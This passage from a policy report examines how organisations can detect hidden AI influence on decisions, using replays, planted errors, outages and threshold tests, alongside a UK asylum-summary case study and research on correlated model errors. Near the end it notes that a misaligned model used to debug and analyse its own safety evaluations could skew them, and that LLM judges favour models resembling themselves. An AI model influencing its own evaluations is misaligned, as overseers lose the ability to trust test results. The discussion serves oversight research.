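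$$q = d(1 - n) + n(1 - d) \quad \Rightarrow \quad d = \frac{q - n}{1 - 2n} = \frac{0.12 - 0.05}{0.90} \approx 0.078$$

This correction matters more when staff are less consistent. If staff changed 20% of decisions on a plain repeat and 27% without the output, the difference would still be 7 points, but $d$ would be almost 12%.

Sampling error is a bigger problem. With 100 files in each half, the 95% margin of error is nearly 8 points either way, so a difference of 7 points could be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 650 files in each half. If each file takes an hour to decide, the test would take 1,300 hours, or about eight months of one person's work. When software makes the decision, a replay may take only minutes. A benefits office whose script sorts letters by an AI urgency rating can sort them again without the rating and see whose place changes.

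An organization should compare the decisions file by file. If an AI summary causes ten wrongful refusals and ten wrongful approvals, the overall approval rate stays the same, although twenty people got the wrong decision.

A replay works only if staff remove the output completely. Deleting the chatbot's page from the city's file would do little if the memo still contained its sentence about admissions. Staff have to trace the wording through the drafts, as when comparing chat logs with version histories, and rebuild the memo without it. They also have to decide whether to leave a gap or insert an accurate human summary, because the two replays test different things.

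The file must also contain only what the original decision-maker could have known. If it includes a later appeal or a news story, the new decision may change for reasons unrelated to AI. People who know they are in a study may also read more carefully than a committee with eleven other items on its agenda. The replay would then underestimate how much the committee relied on the summary.

A sample of files gives an average, but sometimes an organization needs to know about one decision. For the home visits, the city could recruit 40 officials from elsewhere, give half the original memo and half a version with the false sentence corrected, and ask each how they would vote. If 13 of 20 voted to end the visits after reading the original and 6 of 20 after reading the corrected version, the false sentence would have raised the probability of a vote to end them by about 35 percentage points, with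 a margin of error of about 29 points either way because the groups are so small. The result would also describe officials in general, not the nine members who voted.

Replays use records about real people, so the organization needs a lawful reason to show those records to new readers and should remove names where it can. A replay can reveal that someone was probably refused wrongly, so the organization should decide beforehand who will reopen such cases.

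### Planting errors

An organization can adapt the experiments with wrong AI answers to test its own staff. It puts a known mistake in the AI output for some closed or invented files and measures how many more wrong decisions result. If reviewers wrongly refuse 4% of benefit claims when the AI summary is accurate and 34% when it overstates the claimant's income, the planted error caused wrong refusals in about 30% of cases. The test shows both whether reviewers catch errors and whether the errors they miss change decisions, which a plain inspection for mistakes does not.

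*Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues used this design with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
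| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were correct. An organization that looked only at those cases would conclude that its junior staff were as good as its senior staff.

The planted errors need to resemble real ones in kind and frequency. In the radiology, physician and puzzle experiments, between 30% and 50% of the relevant suggestions were wrong. Participants who notice several errors may become suspicious and check more. If a real tool is wrong once in 200 files, staff may stop looking for errors. The experiments could therefore make people look more careful than they are at work. An organization should also plant omissions like the one that misled the hypothetical committee.

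Seeding requires fewer files than replaying because it produces more errors to study per file. A hundred files with errors and a hundred without would easily be enough to detect an effect of 30 points. Most of the work is for experts, who must write plausible errors and establish the right answer for each file.

Planting errors in live cases is much more dangerous than in closed or invented ones. A planted mistake about a drug allergy could kill someone if the person responsible for removing it were off sick. Airports run live tests by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags, but the software immediately notifies the screener that the weapon was fake. An organization that can't guarantee immediate correction should use only closed or invented files. Organizations should also tell staff that tests will happen and not punish individuals for missing an error. Otherwise, staff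 will have a good reason to hide their AI use.

### Agreement, overrides and reading time

People may agree with an AI tool at a high rate whether they review its outputs carefully or not at all. High agreement therefore doesn't settle the common dispute in which organizations defend a tool by pointing out that people make the final decision, and critics respond that those people nearly always agree with it.

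Suppose that in each of two benefits offices, decisions match a tool's recommendation in 960 of 1,000 files. In the first office, caseworkers read every file and decide before they see the recommendation. In the second, they accept almost every recommendation without reading the file, and change 40 because their manager expects some overrides. Both offices have a 96% agreement rate, although the tool changes no decisions in the first and determines almost all of them in the second.

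An organization learns more by checking whether staff override the tool when it is wrong. In the puzzle experiment, participants rejected 20% of wrong answers and 7% of correct ones, so they had a limited ability to tell the two apart. The Allegheny call workers were also more likely to override a score when it was wrong. To make this comparison, an organization needs to know which outputs were wrong, so it must either plant errors or have experts check a random sample.

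An organization can also have staff record a provisional decision on some files before they see the AI output, and a final one after. If they change their decision to match the AI output in 8% of files, and almost never change it when they simply reconsider, the output probably changed about 8% of decisions. This takes only a few minutes per file, and it can protect the people affected because someone has considered each of those cases without AI. But because people like to be consistent, a caseworker who has written down a decision may defend it more stubbornly than one who saw the AI output first. The method also can't detect whether the caseworker privately used a chatbot before recording the provisional decision.

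The time between opening a file and making a decision can prove that someone did not read the whole file. At 250 words a minute, a 12,000-word transcript takes 48 minutes to read, so a caseworker who decides four minutes after first opening it can't have read it all. A long gap is much weaker evidence that they did read it, because the file may have been open during lunch. Most case management systems already record these times, so the data costs almost nothing. But if staff learn that managers judge them by minutes per file, they can easily leave files open for longer.

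### Jumps at a score threshold

Some AI tools turn a score into a label. For example, a grant agency's software might score applications from 0 to 100 and mark those with 70 or more as "recommended". An application with 69 points should be almost as good as one with 70. If the agency funds 30% of the applications just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it, the label probably raised an application's chance of funding by about 18 percentage points.

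Economists call this a *regression discontinuity*. If $D$ is 1 for a funded application and 0 for any other, $s$ is the score and $c$ the threshold, the effect is the size of the jump at $c$:

$$\tau = \lim_{s \downarrow c} E[D \mid s] - \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[D \mid s]$$

An analyst fits a line to the funding rate on each side of the threshold and measures the gap between the two lines at the threshold. With about 100 applications near the threshold on each side, the 18-point gap would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way.

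The comparison assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold. If applications with 70 points also go to a more generous committee, part of the jump is due to that committee. The comparison also assumes that nobody can adjust the scores. An official who favors an applicant with 68 points might edit the application and run the software again until it reaches 70. The analyst can look for this by plotting how many applications get each score, because manipulation would leave unusually few just below 70 and too many at 70.

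The estimate covers only applications near the threshold. It also measures the effect of the label, not of the score as a whole. If committee members ignore the label but read the scores, funding might rise smoothly with each point, with no jump at the threshold, even though the scores influence every decision.

The jump is largest when the AI tool acts as a filter. If it passes on only the top 40 of 400 applications, as in the example at the start of this report, the applicant in 41st place has no chance of a grant.

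This test takes little work if the organization has kept the scores, and it exposes nobody to new risk because the decisions have already been made. But it doesn't work for most chatbot output, such as summaries, which has no score to compare against a threshold.

### Outages and bans

If decisions depend on a chatbot, something should change when it stops working. Researchers have used outages to study people they could not observe directly, without relying on them to admit using a chatbot. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that stock trading fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies with recent news. This suggests that some investors used ChatGPT to interpret news and traded less when they couldn't.

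Outages are particularly useful for finding hidden AI use because they remove every output of a particular chatbot at once, including those on private phones and accounts. Replays and planted errors, by contrast, require the organization to know which output to remove or alter.

An organization can separate the effect of a chatbot outage from other changes on the same day by comparing staff who use the chatbot with staff who don't. Suppose caseworkers who often use it refuse 30% of claims on normal days and 24% during outages, while colleagues who never use it refuse 29% and 28%. Refusals fell by six percentage points among users and one point among the others, so perhaps five points are due to the chatbot. This *difference-in-differences* calculation assumes that both groups' refusal rates would have changed by the same amount without the outage. If an organization doesn't know who uses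 the chatbot, it can compare kinds of work instead, such as long written reports and short forms.

People may switch to another tool or postpone their work, as happened in Italy when the data protection authority's action made ChatGPT unavailable for about four weeks in spring 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose during the same period, so the recovery does not mean that the programmers had learned to work without ChatGPT.

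Kreitmeir and Raschky's later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers found less dramatic effects. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The change in results is a good reason not to rely on one outcome measure from one outage. Both studies also measured how much people produced. A similar measure might show an organization that its caseworkers wrote fewer letters during an outage, but not whether they made different decisions.

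Outages often last only a few hours, so a single office may make too few decisions during one to show whether the tool affects them. Outages may also be more common when demand is high and offices are busiest. If an organization controls the tool, it can avoid this problem by switching it off for randomly chosen teams on randomly chosen days. This is easy to do but may slow the work, and a hospital should not withdraw a tool that catches dangerous drug combinations for the sake of a test. Where a delay could leave someone without money or treatment, the organization needs spare staff before it tries this.

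### Britain's asylum summaries

The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, decides asylum claims. Since April 2026, its caseworkers have had an AI tool that summarizes claimants' interview transcripts, which can be more than 50 pages long. The department says the tool does not influence decisions, and campaigners want it suspended. The evidence published so far is not enough to establish whether the tool influences decisions.

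The Home Office tested the tool in two offices in 2024 and compared caseworkers who had it with colleagues who did not. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the tool saved 23 minutes of reviewing per transcript, or 32%. Decision quality was similar in both groups, and none of the caseworkers interviewed thought that the summaries had influenced their decisions.

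But specialists had checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot did not test whether caseworkers could catch those errors. At most, it shows that summaries already approved by specialists do no obvious harm.

It was also too small to find a moderate effect. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Even if the department had compared outcomes for all these cases, the difference in the share of successful claims would have had a margin of error of up to about 11 percentage points. The Home Office acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test fully for differences between groups of claimants.

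The interviews are also weak evidence. The department interviewed 11 caseworkers, whose job requires them to read everything, so admitting that they relied on a summary would have meant admitting to a lapse. The often-quoted finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries comes from a survey with 26 usable responses, so it represents about six people.

The UK's information regulator, the ICO, decided in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots from someone who had requested it.

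On October 12, 2026, the digital rights organization Open Rights Group published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the result of a six-month investigation. The report draws on ministers' answers and letters to two members of Parliament and on freedom of information requests. It concludes that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July.

| | Pilot, 2024 | After the rollout, April–July 2026 |
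|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Reason to reject a summary | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for factual consistency |
| Share rejected | 9% | 22% at the first review; 15% at the second |

The rollout figures come from Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* and Illingworth's (2026) *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. Of the 203 summaries, 45 failed the first review. Specialists examined 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, or 15% of the 203.

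The error rate may have risen since the pilot, as Open Rights Group concludes, but the department has also changed what counts as a failure. Illingworth found that reviewers now score each summary for relevance, including whether it left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail. A summary that omitted a claimant's account of torture could therefore pass if the rest were accurate and it still seemed useful. The new standard looks more lenient on omissions than the pilot's, which would make the true increase larger than the reported one. With only 203 summaries, however, the 15% figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the evidence of an increase is not overwhelming.

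The 0.3% is also an estimate. It is based on the assumption that the tool wrote one interview summary for each of about 70,000 cases, because nobody outside the department knows the actual number. If the tool wrote fewer summaries, specialists checked a larger share of them.

Specialists can estimate an error rate by checking a small share of the summaries, because the estimate's precision depends mainly on how many they check. A random sample of 203 gives a usable estimate whether the total is 7,000 or 70,000. But checking so few does almost nothing to protect individual claimants. If 15% to 22% of 70,000 summaries were unfit for use, caseworkers received more than 10,000 unfit summaries, and the specialists' sample caught at most 45 of them.

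Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. They may have noticed many errors and corrected for them by reading the transcript, without reporting them, or they may not have noticed. The department should be worried that it received only seven reports when there were probably thousands of failures, but the gap doesn't show which explanation is right.

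The department's main reply is that people remain in charge. Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, wrote in the parliamentary answer *Asylum* that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence. Routine quality checks assess whether they considered every document. According to an earlier answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the Cabinet Office had reviewed and agreed the methods of the pilot evaluations. The department has rejected an independent audit for now because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration" (quoted in Illingworth).

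The rule that caseworkers must read everything would be a safeguard if they followed it. But nothing requires them to compare the summary with the transcript, according to a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group and reported by Electronic Immigration Network. A caseworker who reads a misleading summary first might also interpret the transcript to fit it.

Illingworth argues that the time savings contradict the rule, because caseworkers would otherwise have spent those 23 minutes on the transcript. This point is good but not conclusive, because the evaluation describes the summary as a refresher, and a caseworker who has already read a transcript carefully might use the summary instead of rereading it. However, the pilot's summaries did not indicate where in the transcript each fact came from, so they could not have saved much time by helping people find passages.

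Claimants are best able to notice an omission, but the department does not specifically tell them that it used AI. According to Illingworth, they may correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary.

The department could run much better tests without putting any claimant at risk. It could give caseworkers closed cases, some with the transcript alone and some with the transcript and a summary, and count how many decisions differ beyond what ordinary inconsistency would explain. It could leave an important fact, such as a period in prison, out of some of the summaries and see whether caseworkers still took it into account. For live cases, it could check how long staff had the transcript open before deciding, if its systems record this. Retesting closed cases might suggest that the department had wrongly refused someone who has since left the country or faces removal, so it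 would have to be ready to reopen those claims before it began.

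## What happens when separate decisions rely on the same model?

If the Home Office's summarizing tool tends to leave out a certain kind of fact, it can omit facts of that kind from thousands of asylum cases. A second caseworker who relies on the same summary will miss them too. This is *correlated error*, the tendency of several decisions or reviewers to be wrong on the same cases because they share a source. It makes asking a second person, the usual protection against mistakes, less effective.

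### Why three reviewers can be worth one

Suppose three reviewers judge each benefit claim, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

If three reviewers decide claims by majority vote, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of claims. If all three copy one model without saying so, and that model is also wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in 10% of claims. The rate is the same if only two copy the model, because they outvote the third reviewer whenever the model is wrong.

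Copying also makes agreement misleading. When three independent reviewers all agree, they are wrong about once in 730 claims. Three reviewers who copy the same AI output always agree, and they are wrong once in ten claims. A manager who sees only three matching verdicts can't tell whether the reviewers reached them independently.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. For two reviewers with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both are wrong on the same case as

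$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their errors. If both are wrong 10% of the time, a second check should let through only 1% of cases when $r$ is 0. When $r$ is 0.5, it lets through 5.5%.

For larger groups, statisticians calculate an effective number of independent opinions. If $k$ reviewers have an average correlation of $r$, they count as

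$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Five reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 count as $5/3.4$, or about 1.5, independent reviewers. Averaging cancels the errors that reviewers make separately but not the errors they share, so adding reviewers soon helps very little. At the same correlation, even a thousand reviewers would count as fewer than 1.7. The formula strictly applies to averages of equally reliable estimates, so it is only a rough guide for majority votes.

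### When a better tool makes the overall result worse

Two firms can each have good reason to adopt the same tool and still do worse overall than if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a simple hiring market. Each firm ranks candidates using either its own evaluator, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm, whose ranking is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

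If two firms rank job candidates with the same algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own evaluator instead, it would get that evaluator's first choice, unless the other firm had already hired that person. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that wants to hire two people. The committee can take the top two from today's ranking, or take one and rank the rest again tomorrow. Ranking again can be better because the new ranking might avoid the first one's mistakes.

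Their theorem states that, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt although they would hire better people in total without it. It rests on two conditions:

- When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the runner-up on that list.
- The firm that chooses second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

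The theorem does not cover every more accurate algorithm. A perfect one would identify the two best candidates, so sharing it would do no harm. The result also depends on firms competing for the same people. Two benefits offices don't compete for claimants, so sharing a more accurate tool can't lower the average quality of their decisions in this way.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, were more concerned with the applicants. They measure how often the same people fail everywhere, compared with how often this would happen if the decisions were unrelated:

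$$H = \frac{P(\text{every decision-maker rejects the person})}{P_1 \times P_2 \times \cdots \times P_k}$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of people that decision-maker $i$ rejects. If three employers each reject half of their applicants independently, 12.5% of people are rejected by all three. If the employers run the same model on the same CVs, they all reject the same 50%, so $H$ is 4.

In tests on three datasets, models that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. Failures overlapped more when developers only trained a simple classifier on top of the foundation model than when they adjusted the whole model. So two products built on the same foundation model don't necessarily reject the same people.

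### How often do different models make the same mistake?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a separate collection of 349 models and harder questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

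In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. They also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family but only 67% from a Llama model that had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test. If an organization has one chatbot check another's summaries, the checker will probably overlook many of the errors it would have made itself.

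Some of this agreement is expected because some questions are harder than others, just as two good students will both fail the hardest exam questions without copying from each other. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the data Kim and colleagues used, accounting for differences in question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

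But Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When the researchers analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, they found almost no excess agreement. It reappeared as they added other companies' models. They concluded that they could not tell from the data which explanation was right.

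An agency that wants a second opinion can mostly ignore this dispute. If two models fail on the same files, neither will catch the other's errors, whatever the reason. The dispute matters more to an agency that wants to use shared errors as evidence of AI use, because people also make mistakes on difficult files.

Some measures of correlation also exaggerate how alike models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) defines a forecasting error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Three people who independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by that measure, because their errors would vary only with the outcomes, which are the same for all three. Some of the models had probably also seen some of the outcomes in their training data.

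### Does a different vendor help?

Using models from different vendors makes decisions a little more independent, but far less than one might expect from the number of vendors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another. Answers were correct if they matched what most of 100 people had said. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

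All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number of independent models to 1.9, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different developers.

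Relying on one model is probably worse still. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone.

Chen (2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*) and Gorbett and colleagues also compared models from the same family with models from different families.

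| Test | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, correlation of errors | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, correlation on mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, correlation on harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, correlation of errors | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, false claims that both models accept | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Gorbett and colleagues got these results with simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families accepted slightly more false claims together than pairs from the same family (8.9% compared with 8.4%). A clear drop in correlation does so little to reduce joint errors because, by the formula for two reviewers, correlation accounts for only about half of them in this study. The rest depends on how often each model is wrong by itself. Joint errors ranged from 0.5% to 29%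 across pairs, so a buyer should care more about accuracy than about having two vendors.

Testing both models on the organization's own files is the best guide. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that audits should measure how the models' behavior is related and check that measurement against actual failures.

Testing every pair of models for shared errors can still underestimate how often all the models fail together. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%. When every model is wrong, neither voting among them nor choosing one of them can produce the right answer. A few of those 17 problems may have had faulty answer keys, and newer models would probably solve some of them.

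### Rejected everywhere

Kim and colleagues simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants, using real CVs and 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the employers had used the same model, 75% would have got none.

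In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models from ten developers to choose between pairs of invented applicants. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the models usually preferred the rival. The pre-trained versions of the models excluded 5.6% of applicants, and the finished versions excluded 17.3%. If ten employers each decided by coin toss, they would exclude about 1%.

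Most of this increase came from the finished models being better at judging qualifications, and so agreeing more often about who was weaker, rather than from bias. But they excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones, even though Bone and colleagues had given the same profiles both earlier and later graduation dates. An older applicant could therefore have done worse at nearly every employer, even if each employer had bought a different model. All ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, so larger ones may behave differently.

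### The case for a shared tool

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) distinguish getting an interview from getting a job. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people miss out whether or not employers share an algorithm. Someone ranked second on a shared list gets the next job, while someone ranked second on each employer's separate list may get none.

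Kim and colleagues found some support for this in a simulation of 60 applicants and 30 employers with one job each. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all the employers used the same model. People who could send many applications also had less of an advantage. Someone who applied to all 30 employers was about twice as likely to be hired as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when employers ranked people at random.

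The employers did worse with a single shared model, since they missed more of the best applicants. They did best when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models had more errors in common than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in another model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare there.

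This defense is convincing for jobs or grants, where the number of places is fixed. It is much weaker for asylum or disability benefits, because a wrongful refusal doesn't free a place for anyone else. Hedden and Raghavan themselves accept that if everyone above a set score succeeds, a candidate has a better chance with several different algorithms than with one.

A shared tool can still have advantages in these decisions. It can treat identical claims alike, whereas two caseworkers may decide them differently. If it is biased, investigators have only one system to examine and correct. Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, since they may share training and prejudices. Kohli estimated that ten human answers to the same item counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, still about twice the figure for the nine models.

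A more accurate shared tool can also reduce the total number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to correct. Suppose 10,000 people have valid claims, and everyone makes two appeals if refused. Caseworkers make independent errors 10% of the time. A shared model is wrong 6% of the time, but it gives the same answer at every stage.

| Valid claims still refused | Caseworkers throughout | Shared model throughout | Model first, caseworkers on appeal |
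|---|---|---|---|
| After the first decision | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| After one appeal | 100 | 600 | 60 |
| After two appeals | 10 | 600 | 6 |

The shared model is better for people who never appeal and much worse for those who do. Real caseworkers would correct fewer errors than the table shows, because some files mislead everyone. Even so, using the model for first decisions and keeping it out of appeals keeps most of the advantages of both. If the people who hear appeals secretly paste the files into the same model, the agency will get the results in the middle column while believing it has those in the right column.

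Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining several algorithms into one shared system, which would keep some of the variety, but they doubt this is practical. Kohli's results suggest the gain might be small for language models, because different weightings of the nine models' votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

### Shared mistakes as evidence

Correlated errors can also help an organization find hidden AI use. Correct decisions agree because they are based on the same facts. But a decision can usually be wrong in many ways, so the same unusual mistake in two places suggests a common source.

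Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, were both wrong on about 3,100 of the 14,042 questions (22%). They gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of those (99.87% agreement). Neither company had publicly stated any direct relationship between the models. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show how the models are connected.

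An auditor could look for similar matches between offices. If three cities ended home visits and all cited the same nonexistent review, they almost certainly had a common source. That source might be a chatbot, but the auditor would have to rule out a consultant who worked for all three cities or a memo that officials passed around. Finding no match would be only weak evidence against a shared chatbot, since chatbots can invent different references for the same request, as they did when asked about Adam Kalai's dissertation.

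Ordinary mistakes need a statistical comparison. Suppose an agency sends the same 200 closed files to two offices, and each office decides 90% of them correctly. If there are only two possible decisions and errors are independent, the offices should agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, of the files. If they actually agree on 93%, an established measure that Goel and colleagues built on gives the excess as a share of the most that was possible:

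$$\frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}} = \frac{0.93 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.61$$

Difficult files or shared training could also explain this strong agreement. To distinguish those causes from AI use, the agency would need to know how much the offices agreed before they had chatbots.

A more direct method is to compare the agency's past errors with a model's. Suppose the agency takes 60 decisions from 2025 that were clearly wrong and gives the same files to a language model, which makes the same mistake in 27 of them (45%). The agency then repeats the test with 60 wrong decisions from 2019, when staff had no chatbots, and the model makes the same mistake in 12 (20%). Nobody could have copied the model in 2019, so the 20% shows how often a file misleads people and models alike. The increase of 25 percentage points, which has a margin of error of about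 16 points, suggests that staff used AI in 2025.

The agency can also estimate how many of the 2025 errors came from AI. If the model repeats its own mistakes 80% of the time when asked again, and $a$ is the share of errors that staff took from it, then

$$0.8a + 0.2(1 - a) = 0.45$$

which gives $a \approx 0.42$, so AI may have caused about 25 of the 60 errors. The estimate assumes that the files were equally difficult in both years and that the agency's request resembles what staff typed. It also can't identify which 25 errors they were.

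Models from different companies share so many mistakes that the agency may be able to detect reliance on a chatbot without guessing which one its staff used. The overlap also makes it hard to prove which one it was, because a match with Claude might equally mean that staff used ChatGPT or Gemini.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that, unlike these comparisons, doesn't require anyone to know the correct decision. It involves asking two models separately about a pair of opposite statements, such as "the claimant earned more than the limit" and "the claimant did not earn more than the limit". If both models label both statements true, they must share an error. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both labeled true were false, and the check could prove that at least 11% were. It missed every case in which both models confidently labeled the false statement true and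 the true one false, because such answers contain no contradiction.

### Banks and AI developers

In finance, shared errors can grow because firms' decisions affect one another. If many traders' models recommend selling at once, the sales push prices down and may prompt more selling. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked data and common definitions. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests built around AI. These bodies were warning about what could happen and did not find that common models had already caused a crisis.

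AI developers may depend on a single model more than any bank does. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate itself relied partly on ratings from Anthropic's own Claude models.

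Anthropic disclosed a similar overlap in its safety testing in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model in February 2026. Staff had used the model to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyze the results, partly because time was short. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it.

If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of bug, it may leave that bug in the evaluation software and then miss it when analyzing the results. A model from another company might miss it too. The engineers who supervise this work are a safeguard only if they form some judgments without Claude's help. They could test this by planting a known fault in the evaluation software, without telling Claude or the staff who use it, and seeing whether anyone reports it.

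## Who is accountable when nobody knew that AI was used?

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, described accountability in 2007 as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. When a decision relies on hidden AI output, there may be no one who can properly answer for it, the person who answers may be unable to give the reasons for it, or there may be no record that would allow anyone to review it.

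An organization can lose one of these and keep the others. In the invented city, the nine committee members can answer for ending the home visits because they voted on it. But none of them can defend their reason, that there was "no evidence" of fewer emergency admissions, because the evaluation reported that admissions fell. If the analyst had used an approved chatbot that kept its history, the city would have a good record of that reason, even though nobody had weighed it.

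### What the grants ruling decided about ChatGPT

In the humanities grants case, the government's lawyers argued that ChatGPT, not the government, had sorted the projects by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this argument, comparing it to a comedy character's excuse, "The devil made me do it." She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" because DOGE staff had picked the tool, written the question and set the criterion.

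McMahon also relied on what DOGE did with the answers. Justin Fox copied ChatGPT's rationales word for word into the lists of grants to cancel, and the government could not name one case in which he had read a rationale, disagreed with it and spared the grant. McMahon wrote that once officials adopt such output in an official action, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes."

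This reasoning would probably stop an agency from blaming a chatbot, but it doesn't settle what happens when the real decision-maker is unaware of the AI. Here the real decision-maker, Fox, knew about ChatGPT. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, didn't, but his signature was "simply a fig leaf." One piece of evidence was that McDonald could not say why some grants had survived, such as one to add 200 entries on the Revolutionary era to an encyclopedia of Virginia. McMahon reasoned that someone who can't explain the choices was not meaningfully making them.

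That inference worked because the emails showed who had made the decisions instead. It would be unreliable on its own. The city's committee members couldn't explain the memo's contents either, but only they had the power to end the visits.

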